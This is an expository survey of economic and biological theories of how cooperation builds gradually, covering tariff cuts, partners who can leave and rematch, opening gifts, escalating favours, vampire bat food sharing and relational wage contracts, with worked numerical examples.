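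Other theories rely on different changes in the economy. In *Growth, Specialization, and Trade Liberalization* (Devereux, 1997), trade lets countries specialise, which raises their growth rates. Growth then changes what each country is relatively good at producing, which changes its incentive to impose tariffs. The process can also run in reverse in a second equilibrium, a tariff war, where growth is slow, tariffs keep rising and exports shrink towards zero as a share of income. Commenting on an early version of the model, Staiger notes that the pace of liberalisation depends on how quickly producers learn by doing, regardless of how deep the previous tariff cuts were, whereas in Staiger's own model the size of one cut determines how large the next can be.

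Furusawa and Lai (1999), in *Adjustment costs and gradual trade liberalization*, assume that every worker who changes industry pays a fixed cost. The best self-enforcing path to freer trade between two large countries is then generally gradual, and compensating displaced workers speeds it up. Workers who have left a protected industry would have to pay again to return, so going back to protection is costly for a country.

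Such costs don't by themselves justify gradual cuts. Mussa (1984), in *The Adjustment Process and the Timing of Trade Liberalization*, considers a small country that moves to free trade on its own. If markets work well, people already take the cost of moving into account, so cutting tariffs slowly has no advantage. In Furusawa and Lai's model, countries cut tariffs slowly because they have to enforce the agreement themselves. The total cost in their model is proportional to the number of workers who move. If it rose more than proportionally, even a single planner in charge of both countries would spread out the cuts, as Lockwood and Zissimos (2002) note in *Trade Agreements with Limited Punishments*.

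Investment can have the same effect as workers' skills. In *Gradualism in Free Trade Agreements* (Chisik 1998), firms build capacity they can't convert to other uses and invest in serving one particular trading partner. As these investments grow, the firms' country would lose more if the trading relationship ended, so it can credibly promise lower tariffs.

### Rules that limit retaliation

Lockwood and Thomas gave up irreversibility as an explanation for gradual tariff cuts because governments can always raise a tariff again. Lockwood and Zissimos argue that international rules can nonetheless make tariffs partly irreversible. Countries negotiated most of the post-war cuts under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) later took over. If a country goes back on a tariff commitment, Article XXVIII allows other countries to withdraw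 "substantially equivalent concessions", as quoted in the WTO's index to the article. Lockwood and Zissimos take this to mean that other countries may match the offender's tariff but not exceed it.

Under this rule, countries never reach free trade, however patient they are, for the same reason that players who couldn't lower their levels of cooperation stayed below the efficient level. In the curved example, where a level of 1 is free trade, a country that lowers its level to 0.99 gains almost 0.01 in that period. Its partner then matches it, but even with δ = 0.99 the country loses less than 0.005 in total as a result. A more patient country could still gain from a smaller reduction.

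Limited retaliation alone does not make the cuts gradual, however. If nothing limits the first offence, countries can move immediately to the lowest tariff that the rule can support. Lockwood and Zissimos get gradual cuts when they also assume that the worst an offender can do is fail to make its latest cut. Countries can then go below that tariff, but only in steps, and each step depends on the promise of further cuts.

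The weak point of the 2002 model is its explanation of why countries obey the rules. Lockwood and Zissimos assume that countries never retaliate too harshly or raise their own tariffs because they would lose too much political goodwill, but concede that they have not derived this cost from anything more basic. Zissimos (2007) goes further in *The GATT and gradualism*, showing that sufficiently patient countries have an incentive to limit their own offences under GATT's procedures for settling disputes.

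Legal history gives some support to the assumption about retaliation. Vidigal (2025) argues in *Not So Member-driven After All* that GATT's secretariat largely developed the present system of remedies in the 1950s and 1960s. These remedies are meant to make an offender comply again, and they don't compensate countries for past harm. They are very different from the permanent tariff war that countries threaten in Staiger's model.

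### Getting used to cooperation

In all these theories, players care only about what they receive. But people also compare it with what they are used to, and they tend to dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. *Gradual Development and Rough Transition of Cooperation with Reference Dependence* (Onoda, 2023) shows that this alone can make cooperation gradual, even when the players know everything about each other and can reduce their cooperation at any time.

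Each player has a reference point, rₜ, which follows past payoffs. If uₜ is the payoff in period t, then

rₜ₊₁ = ρrₜ + (1 − ρ)uₜ,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly he adjusts. When his payoff falls below the reference point, he suffers an extra loss of η for each unit of the shortfall. A player who cheats loses future cooperation, as usual, and on top of that he feels the loss more keenly if he has become used to a good relationship.

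For example, with the curved payoff y − x²/2, δ = 0.25 and no loss aversion, the players go to 0.5 in the first period and stay there. If instead η = 1, ρ = 0.8 and both reference points start at zero, the players can begin at about 0.61, then move to 0.65, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.73, and keep rising towards a limit of about 0.82. As they get used to each higher payoff, a breakdown becomes more painful, which makes the next rise possible. The first level is already above 0.5 because a cheat's one good period raises his reference point and makes the bad periods that follow feel worse.

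Loss aversion increases cooperation from the start, whereas doubts about a partner usually reduce early cooperation. When players are more patient or more loss-averse, cooperation can reach the efficient level.

Bad news has the opposite effect. Onoda considers 15 firms that collude to keep profits high. When a sixteenth joins, each firm's profit has to fall. The original firms are still used to the old profit, so they have an extra reason to cheat, to avoid part of the loss. Their profits drop below the new long-run level and recover only as they get used to earning less. When a firm leaves instead, the others' profits rise steadily without overshooting.

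Onoda suggests that the model also applies to trade agreements. This requires countries to act as if they were loss-averse, and Onoda acknowledges that economists have much better evidence of loss aversion in individuals.

### What the record of tariff cuts can show

Lockwood and Zissimos put the trade-weighted average tariff of developed countries at about 50 per cent after the Second World War and about 5 per cent in 2002. They want to explain why tariffs fell over several rounds of negotiation and why the cuts stopped short of free trade.

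Neither fact helps much in deciding which theory is right. Zissimos predicts that tariffs will never reach zero, but cuts can also stop at a positive tariff in Staiger's model if the countries are not patient enough. The slow pace fits all of these theories, as well as an explanation based on bargaining. Chan argues in *Gradualism in the GATT* that countries held back concessions in the early rounds so that they would have something to offer in later ones.

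Tariffs fell gradually even before GATT existed. Furusawa and Kamihigashi (2011) point out in *Threats or Promises?* that Britain cut tariffs unilaterally in the 1840s and that most European countries gradually followed until the 1880s. GATT's rules therefore can't be necessary for gradual liberalisation, although they may have shaped the cuts made after 1947.

Furusawa and Kamihigashi explain the British case with a model in which two countries take turns setting tariffs. One makes a small cut, and the other responds because it expects a further cut in return. If it doesn't respond, the first country leaves its tariff where it is. The model doesn't require any change in the economy, and cooperation can recover after a country cheats. Furusawa and Kamihigashi prefer this account partly because countries seldom retaliate harshly. But countries never have to carry out a threat that works, so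 rare retaliation is weak evidence against theories that rely on threats.

Data on individual industries could distinguish between the theories better than average tariffs can. If Staiger is right, governments should make deeper cuts where workers displaced by an earlier round have since lost their old skills. If moving costs drive the process, as in Furusawa and Lai, countries that compensate displaced workers should liberalise faster. In the early version of Devereux's model, tariffs should track productivity growth whether or not the previous round cut them deeply.

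A failed round of trade talks would be another test. Staiger predicts that tariffs will rise once governments stop expecting further cuts. Under the limits that Lockwood and Zissimos assume, a government would lose too much by raising a tariff, so tariffs seem more likely to stay where they are. When Staiger wrote, many people feared that the Uruguay Round of GATT talks would collapse, but governments completed it. The Doha Round, which began in 2001, stalled. But tariffs can rise for many reasons unrelated to trade talks, so a rise after a stalled round would support Staiger only if it were concentrated in industries whose displaced workers could still return to their old jobs.

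## Partners who can leave and start again with a stranger

A country that breaks a trade agreement still has to deal with the same countries afterwards, but a borrower who defaults can sometimes move to another city and find a lender who has never heard of him. If starting again is this easy, the threat of permanent defection by the old partner doesn't deter him.

In *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, Ghosh and Ray (2023) review theories of cooperation in a large population where anyone without a partner meets a new one at random. Partners stay together for another period only if both want to. Nobody knows what a new partner did in the past, so nobody can tell a cheat from someone whose last partner cheated him.

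### What a new start has to cost

Suppose everyone plays the linear game with β = 2 and cooperates fully with each new partner. A player who cooperates gets 1 per period, but one who cheats and leaves gets 2, and can get 2 again by cheating the next partner. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that for this reason no equilibrium has everyone cooperating at the first meeting, however patient the players are.

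Let Wₜ be the value of a relationship from its period t onwards, so that W₁ is the value of a new one. A player who cheats when the level of cooperation is cₜ gains (β − 1)cₜ. In the next period he is at the start of a new relationship instead of in period t + 1 of the old one. He therefore keeps to the plan if

(β − 1)cₜ ≤ δ(Wₜ₊₁ − W₁).

To deter cheating, an existing partnership has to be worth more than a new one. If the level of cooperation never changes, the two are worth the same and a cheat loses nothing by starting again, so no constant level above zero can be sustained. But if every relationship begins with a period of low cooperation, a cheat has to go through that period again with his next partner.

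The simplest opening phase is T periods at zero, followed by full cooperation. A cheat then gains β − 1 today, and in each of the next T periods he gets nothing when he could have had 1. The condition becomes

β − 1 ≤ δ + δ² + … + δᵀ.

With β = 2 and δ = 0.6, a cheat gains 1 from cheating. He loses 0.6 if the opening phase lasts one period, 0.96 if it lasts two and about 1.18 if it lasts three, so the phase must last at least three periods to deter cheating. The table shows the minimum length for other values.

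| Discount factor δ | β = 1.5 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 period | 3 periods | impossible |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the impossible case, δ is below the plain game's threshold of 1 − 1/β.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara derive the same condition for a game with only two actions, in which each player survives to the next period with probability δ. A partnership lasts only if both survive, so δ² replaces δ. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 32, cheating on a cooperator gives 60, mutual defection gives nothing and δ² is 0.875. Cheating therefore gains a player 28. If new partners defect for one period before cooperating, a cheat who has to start again loses 0.875 × 32, also 28, so one period is just enough to deter cheating.

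When players can choose intermediate levels of cooperation, they can give up no more in the opening phase than is needed to deter cheating. With β = 2 and δ = 0.8, lasting full cooperation is worth 5, and cheating is deterred only if a new relationship is worth at most 3.75. Two periods at zero before full cooperation would reduce its value to 3.2, but zero in the first period and 0.6875 in the second make it exactly 3.75. Ghosh and Ray prove that this limit applies to every convention that deters cheating, and that the best conventions reach it.

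Many other paths reach it too, including the gradual one that players in the linear game follow when they can never lower their cooperation. The theory therefore determines how much payoff players must give up in the opening phase, but not how long that phase lasts. Raising cooperation slowly is no better than waiting briefly and then raising it all at once.

The players may also stop short of the efficient level. With the curved payoff y − x²/2 and δ = 0.8, they could eventually reach the efficient level of 1, but the opening phase this requires cuts the average payoff from a new relationship to 0.375. If they stop at a level of 0.8, the opening phase needs to reduce payoffs by less, and the average is 0.4, the highest possible.

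In *Building Trust* (1996), Datta studies borrowers and lenders who have no private information and finds that average trust still builds slowly, and never falls, in the symmetric equilibrium that is best for lenders. Kranton's *The formation of cooperative relationships*, also from 1996, describes the low payoffs at the start as a "bond" that new partners post. Simple strategies with such a bond achieve the most cooperation possible when people can always start again with someone new.

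All this assumes a population so large that the wider effects of cheating never reach the cheat. In a small population, players could deter him by defecting against everyone once somebody has cheated them, so that defection spreads and eventually comes back to him. Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed in the 1990s that this can work if players are patient enough. Ghosh and Ray doubt that it would work in a large, anonymous society.

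### Why two new partners would skip the opening phase

An opening phase makes new relationships unattractive by wasting part of every relationship. Two people who have just met have no reason to go through it themselves as long as everyone else does.

In the example with β = 2 and δ = 0.8, suppose that new relationships are worth 3.75 everywhere else. If two new partners agree to cooperate fully at once, their relationship is worth 5 to each of them. Neither will cheat, because he would gain 1 today and lose 0.8 × (5 − 3.75) = 1 later. So they skip the opening phase. But every other pair can reason the same way, and once enough of them do, a new relationship is worth nearly as much as an old one, so a partner who cheats again gains more than he loses.

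Renegotiation is a more damaging problem here than in the plain game, where it arises only after somebody has cheated, because every new pair has a reason to abandon the convention at its first meeting. Other ways of making a new start less attractive, such as requiring an expensive gift to each new partner, face the same objection.

Kranton recognises that new partners may want to forgo the bond, but finds that they prefer to keep it if each is unsure enough about how much the other values the future. Ghosh and Ray gave a similar answer in 1996. They assume that some people are myopic: they care only about the current period and always defect. This gives patient players a reason of their own to be careful with a stranger.

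Suppose 60 per cent of the people looking for a partner are patient and the rest are myopic, again with β = 2 and δ = 0.8. Any positive level of cooperation in the first period tests whether a partner is patient. Two patient players who pass the test cooperate fully from then on. A patient player who meets a myopic one loses what he gave and looks for someone else.

In the equilibrium that Ghosh and Ray describe, the test level here is about 0.62 and a new relationship is worth about 3.71 to a patient player. If he cheats during the test, he saves 0.62 whoever his partner is. He loses the chance to continue, but only if his partner is patient too, so the expected loss is

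0.6 × 0.8 × (5 − 3.71) ≈ 0.62.

If the pair started at 1 instead, each would gain 1 by cheating while risking only 0.62. They couldn't trust each other at that level, so they would gain nothing by renegotiating. After the test, they know that both are patient. The loss from cheating then rises to about 1.03, which is enough to support full cooperation.

The myopic players reduce the patient players' payoffs very little in this example. Without them, the best convention would make a new relationship worth 3.75 instead of 3.71, but patient players wouldn't stick to it. The risk of meeting a cheat discourages players from cheating and starting again with a stranger, much as a long opening phase would, and no pair can agree to skip this risk.

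This works only if enough of the people looking for a partner are cheats. In this example, if more than about 61 per cent of them were patient, a player who left would find another patient partner too quickly. A longer opening phase could correct this, but new pairs would again want to skip it. Ghosh and Ray prove that such a limit always exists. Below it, the convention that pairs choose for themselves is also the best one for patient players as a group, even though each pair ignores how its choice affects everyone else.

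This answer involves only a little gradualism, since cooperation jumps to its final level after one test. The test may also be tiny. In the example, if fewer than half of the people looking for a partner are patient, a test loses money on average, so patient players keep it as small as they can.

Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria get a slower rise in cooperation by assuming that bad types want to cooperate but sometimes can't. Players then learn little about a partner from one good period and need many. Ghosh and Ray are working on a version with many degrees of patience. They expect cooperation to rise steadily until it levels off, with the less patient players leaving along the way to start again with someone else. They have not yet published full proofs.

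Ghosh and Ray also consider relationships in which only one side can cheat, such as those between employers and workers. An employer with more bargaining power makes a worker wait longer for his rewards. If all employers do this, a worker who loses his job faces another long wait, so he has more to lose by shirking. They suggest that stronger employers could therefore increase the total gains from employment, although workers starting a new job would be worse off.

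### Populations that discipline themselves

Ghosh and Ray assume that cheats are a different kind of person, as do Rafael Rob and Huanxing Yang in a later, similar model. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that identical players can end up behaving differently, and that this mix of behaviour can itself deter cheating.

In their main example, each player gets 55 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 60 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player survives to the next period with probability 0.95. If everyone defects for one period with each new partner and then cooperates, the average payoff is about 49.6 per period.

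Now suppose some players cooperate immediately while others wait one period. Two players of the same kind stay together. When the two kinds meet, the one who cooperates gets −1, the one who waits gets 60, and they separate. The two strategies do equally well, averaging about 54.4 each, when roughly nine in ten of the people looking for a partner cooperate immediately.

This mixture is stable because waiting to exploit early cooperators becomes more profitable when there are more of them and less profitable when there are slightly fewer. A player in a lasting partnership has a reason not to cheat, because he would then have to look for a new partner, who might exploit him. Most new pairs can therefore cooperate from their first meeting, even though not everyone can.

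Jan Eeckhout's 2006 model also reduces the need for a slow start. Players use a visible characteristic that has nothing to do with the game, such as skin colour, to decide which strangers to cooperate with immediately. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara explain that this can make everyone better off than the best convention that treats all new pairs alike. Their own mixture gives a similar benefit without such a signal.

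In *Diverse Behavior Patterns in a Symmetric Society with Voluntary Partnerships* (2016), the same two economists doubt that everyone in a very large society could coordinate on an opening phase. They build on an equilibrium from their earlier work with Nobue Suzuki that doesn't require such a phase. In it, some players always cooperate and stay with anyone who does the same, while others cheat and leave every time.

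For example, suppose players in the linear game can choose only 0 or 1, with β = 2 and δ = 0.9. If a third of the people looking for a partner are cooperators, both strategies give an average payoff of two thirds per period. With an opening phase of two periods, everyone would average 0.81, about 0.14 more than without one.

The 2016 paper adds a large family of equilibria in which players tolerate a bad start. A player who leaves can expect to meet a random stranger. If he and his current partner stay together and choose their next strategies in the same proportions as the strangers do, he does just as well by staying. Some pairs then reach lasting cooperation immediately, and others only after many periods, possibly with some cheating along the way. All these equilibria give the same average payoff, so we can't tell from the payoff alone how long pairs will take to start cooperating.

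Ghosh and Ray object that such mixtures depend on players being exactly indifferent between cooperating and cheating. Two new partners could agree on slightly different terms that made cooperation strictly better for both, and then neither would cheat. Opening phases face the same objection. It is weaker if people follow habits that spread because they work well than if each pair works out the best available plan. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara interpret their equilibria as habits of this kind.

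### When the freedom to leave helps

An outside option usually makes cooperation harder. *Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options* (Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda, 2009) gives an example in which mutual cooperation pays 7, cheating pays 9 and mutual defection pays 1. Without an exit, the players can cooperate forever if δ is at least 1/4. If one of them can leave at the end of any period and get 6 per period from then on, the threshold rises to 2/3.

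Uncertainty about the outside option can undo some of this damage. Let δ be 0.6, and suppose each period brings the player an outside option worth either 7.5 or 4.5 per period for ever, with equal probability. The average is still 6, so cheating and then taking whatever comes is worth 18, as before. Cooperating for ever would be worth only 17.5, but he can now cooperate until the better option arrives, which is worth about 18.04, so he no longer wants to cheat.

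Waiting for a good offer is more attractive with a cooperative partner than with a hostile one. Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda find that this benefit is weaker when both players have outside options, because either may lose a good partner before getting a good offer himself. In Furusawa and Kawakami's model, by contrast, the chance that a partner will leave reduces cooperation at first.

The freedom to leave also lets cooperators get away from cheats. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) simulate populations of 100 players whose strategies change by mutation and selection. In some simulations, players must stay with their partners until chance separates them, while in others they can also choose to leave. Across a wide range of benefits and continuation probabilities, average cooperation is 42 per cent higher when players can leave. That figure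 depends on the range of values chosen, but in every combination tested, cooperation is at least as high with the option to leave as without it.

This seems to conflict with the result that not everyone can cooperate at the first meeting. But that result concerns the most cooperative equilibrium, while the simulations measure how much time populations spend in equilibria of every kind, including those with no cooperation. Leaving changes this in two ways:

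- Cooperators stay with each other, while players who defect keep losing their partners. This makes some cooperative equilibria more stable than similar ones in which players can punish only by defecting.
- Populations escape more easily from universal defection. When everyone defects, a player who also leaves after each period does no worse than the rest, so this habit can spread by chance. A newcomer can then succeed by defecting once, staying, and cooperating if his partner has stayed too.

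In the second case, two cooperators can recognise each other by their willingness to stay after an uncooperative first period. The opening phase therefore helps cooperation begin and also deters cheats later.

A laboratory experiment, *Mutual choice of partner and communication in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018), also found that cooperation rose strongly when subjects could form partnerships by mutual consent, which let them keep a partner who returned their cooperation. This supports the idea that choosing partners helps, but it doesn't show that people use a costly opening phase to deter cheats, because the subjects may simply have been avoiding bad partners.

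## Gifts, favours and wages

A slow start discourages people from leaving one partner for another, but new partners can achieve the same effect in a single day by exchanging gifts. Carmichael and MacLeod (1997), in *Gift Giving and the Evolution of Cooperation*, argue that a custom of exchanging gifts at the start of a relationship can support trust between people who are free to leave. They also predict that the gifts will often be nearly useless.

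### An opening gift instead of a slow start

Corbett (2008), in *Gift Giving Between Computational Agents in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, restates their model with numbers. Two strangers meet, hand over gifts at the same time and then play a prisoners' dilemma. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 19 and the other gets nothing. Partners who have both cooperated stay together and give no more gifts. In every period there is a 25 per cent chance that both die, so the discount factor δ is 0.75. A payoff of 1 per period for life is therefore worth 4.

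Without gifts, cooperating with one partner for life is worth 40. A cheat who finds a new trusting partner every period gets 19 each time, which is worth 76. Suppose custom requires partners to exchange gifts when they first meet, and each partner's gift costs him g more than the one he receives is worth to him. A cooperator loses g once, while a serial cheat loses it every period.

| Net cost of the gift, g | Value of cooperating | Value of cheating every partner |
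|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 76 |
| 10 | 30 | 36 |
| 12 | 28 | 28 |
| 13 | 27 | 24 |
| 36 | 4 | −68 |

The smallest gift that deters cheating costs 12. In general, if cooperation pays A and cheating pays B, a cheat gains B − A today and has to pay for another gift in the next period if he is still alive. He therefore cooperates if

B − A ≤ δg.

The gift also has an upper limit, which is 36 in the example. With a gift that large, a lifetime of cooperation is worth no more than a lifetime of mutual defection without gifts. A gift can satisfy both limits only if δ is above (B − A)/(B − 1), which is 0.5 here. The threshold is the same in a repeated game where partners must stay together and punish cheating with permanent defection. Gifts can therefore replace that threat, but they don't help players who are too impatient for it to work.

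A gift deters cheats only by the amount that its cost to the giver exceeds its value to the receiver. If two partners exchange equal amounts of cash, neither loses anything, and a cheat gets back from each victim exactly what he gives. A bouquet that costs 16 and gives the receiver pleasure worth 3 counts as a gift of 13 in the table. The model gives one possible reason why, as Corbett remarks, it is nice to bring flowers on a date but inappropriate to bring their value in cash.

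The gift also has to lose its value quickly, as flowers and dinners do. If a cheat could pass each bouquet on to his next victim, he would pay for only the first, and his lifetime payoff would be 60, compared with 27 for a cooperator. Corbett calls such players "parasite recyclers" and notes that they can take over a population.

The players could also deter cheating without gifts, by defecting for the first two periods with each new partner. One period is not enough, because a cheat would gain 9 and lose only 6.75. With two periods of defection, a new relationship would be worth 24.25. With a gift of 12, it is worth 28, and the partners cooperate fully from the start. An opening phase with intermediate levels of cooperation could also reach 28 at best. The gift therefore wastes as much as the best slow start, but all of the waste comes at the beginning.

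In Carmichael and MacLeod's model, players follow customs, and successful customs spread. Two strangers who instead thought the exchange through would agree to skip the gifts, just as they would skip an opening phase. Carmichael and MacLeod look for a custom that is neutrally stable, meaning that a small group of newcomers with a different strategy would do no better than everyone else. Corbett simulated 100 players, most of whom copied either their parents or the most successful strategy of the previous generation, and found that gifts could lead to cooperation.

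In this model everyone gives the opening gift, including people who mean to cheat, so the recipient learns nothing about the giver from it. In Colin Camerer's earlier model, from 1988, gifts are signals. Corbett explains that if the gifts are the right size, only people who intend to invest in the relationship will give them. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to check whether people who later cheated had given gifts as readily as those who didn't.

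### Favours that grow

Partners can also begin with small favours and make them larger. In 1998 the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a strategy of this kind, which they called "raise the stakes", for a prisoners' dilemma in which players choose how much to give. A player who follows it does three things:

- In the first round, he gives a small amount.
- If his partner gave at least as much as he did, he gives a little more in the next round.
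- If his partner gave less, he gives only what the partner gave.

Two such players who start at 1 and go up by 1 each time will give 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Against someone who never gives, the player loses his first small favour and then stops. He also responds to partners who give slightly less than they receive, a subtle kind of cheating that is impossible when players can only cooperate or defect. Roberts and Sherratt found that the strategy could spread in a population of players who gave nothing, and that others could not effectively exploit it.

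Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli replied in 1999 that the raise-the-stakes strategy evolves into defection. Slightly less generous versions of a strategy may gradually replace it, even if it does well against a fixed list of rivals.

The linear game shows one way this can happen. Suppose that each unit a player gives lowers his own payoff by 2 and raises his partner's by 3, and that two players following the "raise the stakes" strategy have reached the maximum of 10 units. Each gets a net payoff of 10 per round. A mutant follows the same strategy but never gives more than 9. Its partner gives 10, receives only 9, and drops to 9. When the mutant matches that, the partner goes back to 10. The partner therefore gives 9.5 on average while the mutant always gives 9, so the mutant gets 10.5 per round, 0.5 more than the original players get from each other.

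As the mutants spread, they increasingly meet each other and get only 9. But an original player who meets a mutant gets 8, so the mutants still do better. Once they have taken over, a new mutant that stops at 8 can replace them in the same way, and so on until nobody gives anything. This particular mutant has no advantage if the giver of a favour loses less than half of what the receiver gains, so the danger is greatest when the gains from cooperation are small.

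Wahl and Nowak (1999), in *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a different family of strategies, in which a player's next offer is a linear function of the partner's last one. Players in their model sometimes make errors. The cooperative strategies that could resist defectors started with high offers, always offered more than the partner had just given, and offered full cooperation only to a partner who did the same.

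For example, a player might offer 20 per cent of the maximum plus 80 per cent of his partner's last offer. If two such players began at zero, their offers would rise to 20 per cent, 36 per cent, 49 per cent and so on, approaching full cooperation. They would recover in the same way after an error. Successful players build cooperation gradually like this only when something has gone wrong, because the first of the three features means that they do not begin at zero.

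Raise the stakes compares the partner's last offer with the player's own, so it falls outside the family of strategies Wahl and Nowak studied, and their result does not directly refute it. Later work, however, counts against slow escalation. André and Day (2007) conclude that only perfect reciprocity is evolutionarily stable in this kind of game, and two players who return exactly what they receive never raise the level of cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes another model, in which a generous strategy earns the highest possible payoff against itself but uncooperative strategies can always invade.

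People still seem to raise the stakes. Roberts and Renwick (2003), in *The Development of Cooperative Relationships*, let subjects give money to a partner over several rounds and doubled every donation. Subjects gave more as the rounds went on, both to a partner who was free to choose and to a stooge who always matched them. They also tended to raise or lower their donations when their partner did. However, *The Robustness of the 'Raise-The-Stakes' Strategy* reports that subjects in earlier experiments started with moderate donations instead of minimal ones. Their behaviour fell between the cautious opening of raise-the-stakes and the high offers that did well in Wahl and Nowak's model.

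### Grooming before food in vampire bats

A vampire bat that has failed to feed may get a meal from another bat, which regurgitates some of the blood it has drunk. Sharing blood is a much greater sacrifice than grooming, so grooming could serve as a first test of a new partner.

Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, put unfamiliar bats together and watched for 15 months to see how food sharing developed. They caught 19 adult females at one site in Panama and eight at another, about 215 kilometres away. They first introduced bats from the two sites in small cages, either in pairs or in groups of one stranger and three bats that already knew each other. Later they moved the bats into one large cage with others born in captivity.

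To find out who would help whom, the researchers withheld food from one bat for a night and a day, returned her to the others for an hour and filmed what happened. They did this 638 times after the introductions began. Grooming developed in 52 per cent of the possible new relationships, but food sharing in only 11 per cent.

Grooming usually seems to have come before food sharing. In 40 per cent of the new food-sharing pairs, the researchers saw the bats groom each other before the first trial in which one fed the other. If the order had been random, they would have expected 12 per cent. A bat also groomed her future donor more and more often before the first donation, but the increase did not continue afterwards. Among adult strangers, grooming increased even in pairs that never shared food, but it increased faster in those that did.

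Food donations were also reciprocal. In 13 pairs of former strangers, each bat fed the other at some point, compared with fewer than five such pairs expected by chance.

Proximity is unlikely to explain the link between grooming and later food, as it would if the bats groomed and fed whoever was nearby. Carter and colleagues checked this by looking at the small cages, where all the bats were close together, and found that the link was stronger there than in the large cage.

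Strangers also began grooming and sharing food faster when they were alone in pairs than in groups of four that included familiar partners. In those groups, familiar bats shared food in six of 11 possible cases and strangers in two of 20. A bat with a reliable partner nearby has a better outside option and less reason to invest in a stranger.

This is good evidence that new relationships between bats begin with undemanding favours and move on to more demanding ones, but weaker evidence that the bats use the raise-the-stakes strategy. Under that strategy, a player gives less when his partner fails to respond. Carter and colleagues did not prevent any bat from returning a favour to see what its partner would do, though they say that future experiments should. The bats also moved from one kind of favour to another, while a player in Roberts and Sherratt's game gives more of the same thing.

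Carter, Ripperger and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted*, re-examined videos of the first six hours that strangers spent together. In the 26 pairs they could follow, neither friendly nor aggressive behaviour clearly predicted grooming or food sharing over the next ten months. The sample was small, but the result was similar in a second study of 20 other bats, which wore proximity sensors. Their time in contact during the first day did not strongly predict grooming over the next four months. The bats' relationships seem to depend on a longer history, which fits a gradual process better than one brief test of a new partner.

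### Wages that start high

Employers often can't specify or enforce how hard someone should work. George Akerlof suggested in 1982 that employers and workers deal with this problem partly by exchanging gifts. In Corbett's summary, workers do more than the required minimum, and the firm responds with higher wages or the promise of promotion. A cautious employer could start with a modest wage for modest effort and build up the exchange from there.

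Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, found that successful partners in a laboratory labour market did not do this. Their subjects played firms and workers for a fixed number of periods, with more workers than jobs. Firms could make a wage offer to everyone or to one particular worker. The experiment had three versions:

- Workers chose their own effort, and firms could recognise workers they had hired before.
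- Workers chose their own effort, but firms could not recognise them, so no lasting relationship could form.
- A third party enforced the agreed effort.

In the first version, many firms and workers kept trading with each other, and the market came to resemble "a collection of bilateral trading islands". The successful long relationships had generous wages and high effort from the start. When a third party enforced effort, long relationships disappeared. Firms made most of their offers publicly, did not share their gains generously and did not care whom they hired.

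The high starts were found in relationships that lasted, so they don't show how a typical relationship began or that a generous first wage made a relationship last. But if partners in this market had needed to build trust slowly, the lasting relationships would have started low instead.

Jobs were scarce in this experiment, but the prospect of unemployment can't be the only thing that made workers reliable. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, ran another experiment with more jobs than workers, so a worker who lost one job could easily find another. Informal agreements still produced just as much effort.

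The fixed number of periods may explain why wages started high. Suppose a job lasts ten periods and pays a worker 10 more per period than he could get elsewhere. If he shirks in the first period and loses the job, he gives up 90 in later periods. By the ninth period he has only 10 to lose, and in the last period nothing. The employer can therefore ask for the most effort at the start. If she starts with a low wage and little effort, she wastes the periods in which the threat of dismissal is strongest.

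If every worker were selfish and everyone knew it, this threat would not work, because workers would shirk in the last period and therefore in every earlier one. David Kreps and three colleagues showed in 1982 how cooperation can survive in a finite game when players think their partner might be committed to returning cooperation. Selfish players then imitate committed ones for a while, but they have less reason to do so as the end approaches. In the standard trust game with a fixed end, theory predicts that trust falls over time, even towards a partner with a perfect record.

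Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building Trust*, conclude that relationships can't generally build up gradually in finitely repeated games, and cite as evidence the high starts that Brown and colleagues observed. One exception is the advice game of Atakan and colleagues, in which the stakes rise towards a known last period.

When employment has no known end, the value of the remaining relationship need not shrink, so an employer can take time to learn about a worker before relying on him. Kartal and colleagues describe a group of models in which a low-stakes testing period leads to efficient trade. The group includes Halac (2012), *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, which studies informal agreements when the value of the relationship is uncertain. Halac gives the example of Eastman Kodak, where workers worried about constant restructuring and a possible takeover.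 The company eventually had to guarantee severance pay and other benefits in a formal plan.

Starting low isn't always best in an indefinite relationship, however. Suppose that at full wages a cooperative worker brings the employer a gain of 100 per period and an uncooperative one a loss of 100. At a tenth of the stakes, the gain and the loss are each 10. Uncooperative workers always shirk, so one period at either level identifies them. If 40 per cent of workers are cooperative, the employer expects to lose 20 in the first period at full wages but only 2 at the lower stakes, so she should start low. If 60 per cent are cooperative, she expects to gain 20 at full wages but only 2 at the lower stakes, so she should start at full wages.

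The firms in the experiment may therefore have offered high wages from the start because they expected most workers to repay a good wage, rather than because they knew when the game would end. If Akerlof is right, a low wage would also have been a poor test of workers, since it might have discouraged those who would have responded well to a high one. Brown and colleagues varied whether a third party enforced effort and whether firms could recognise workers, but every version had a known end. Separating these explanations would require running the same market with and without a fixed last period.

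Evidence from a real workplace suggests that reciprocity may grow with time. Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer arranged for a tree-planting firm to give its workers an unexpected gift. Corbett reports that the workers planted more that day, after allowing for the weather, and that those who had been with the firm longer responded more strongly. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that repeated contact brings workers and managers closer. But the stronger response could also arise because workers who are inclined to return favours stay longer.

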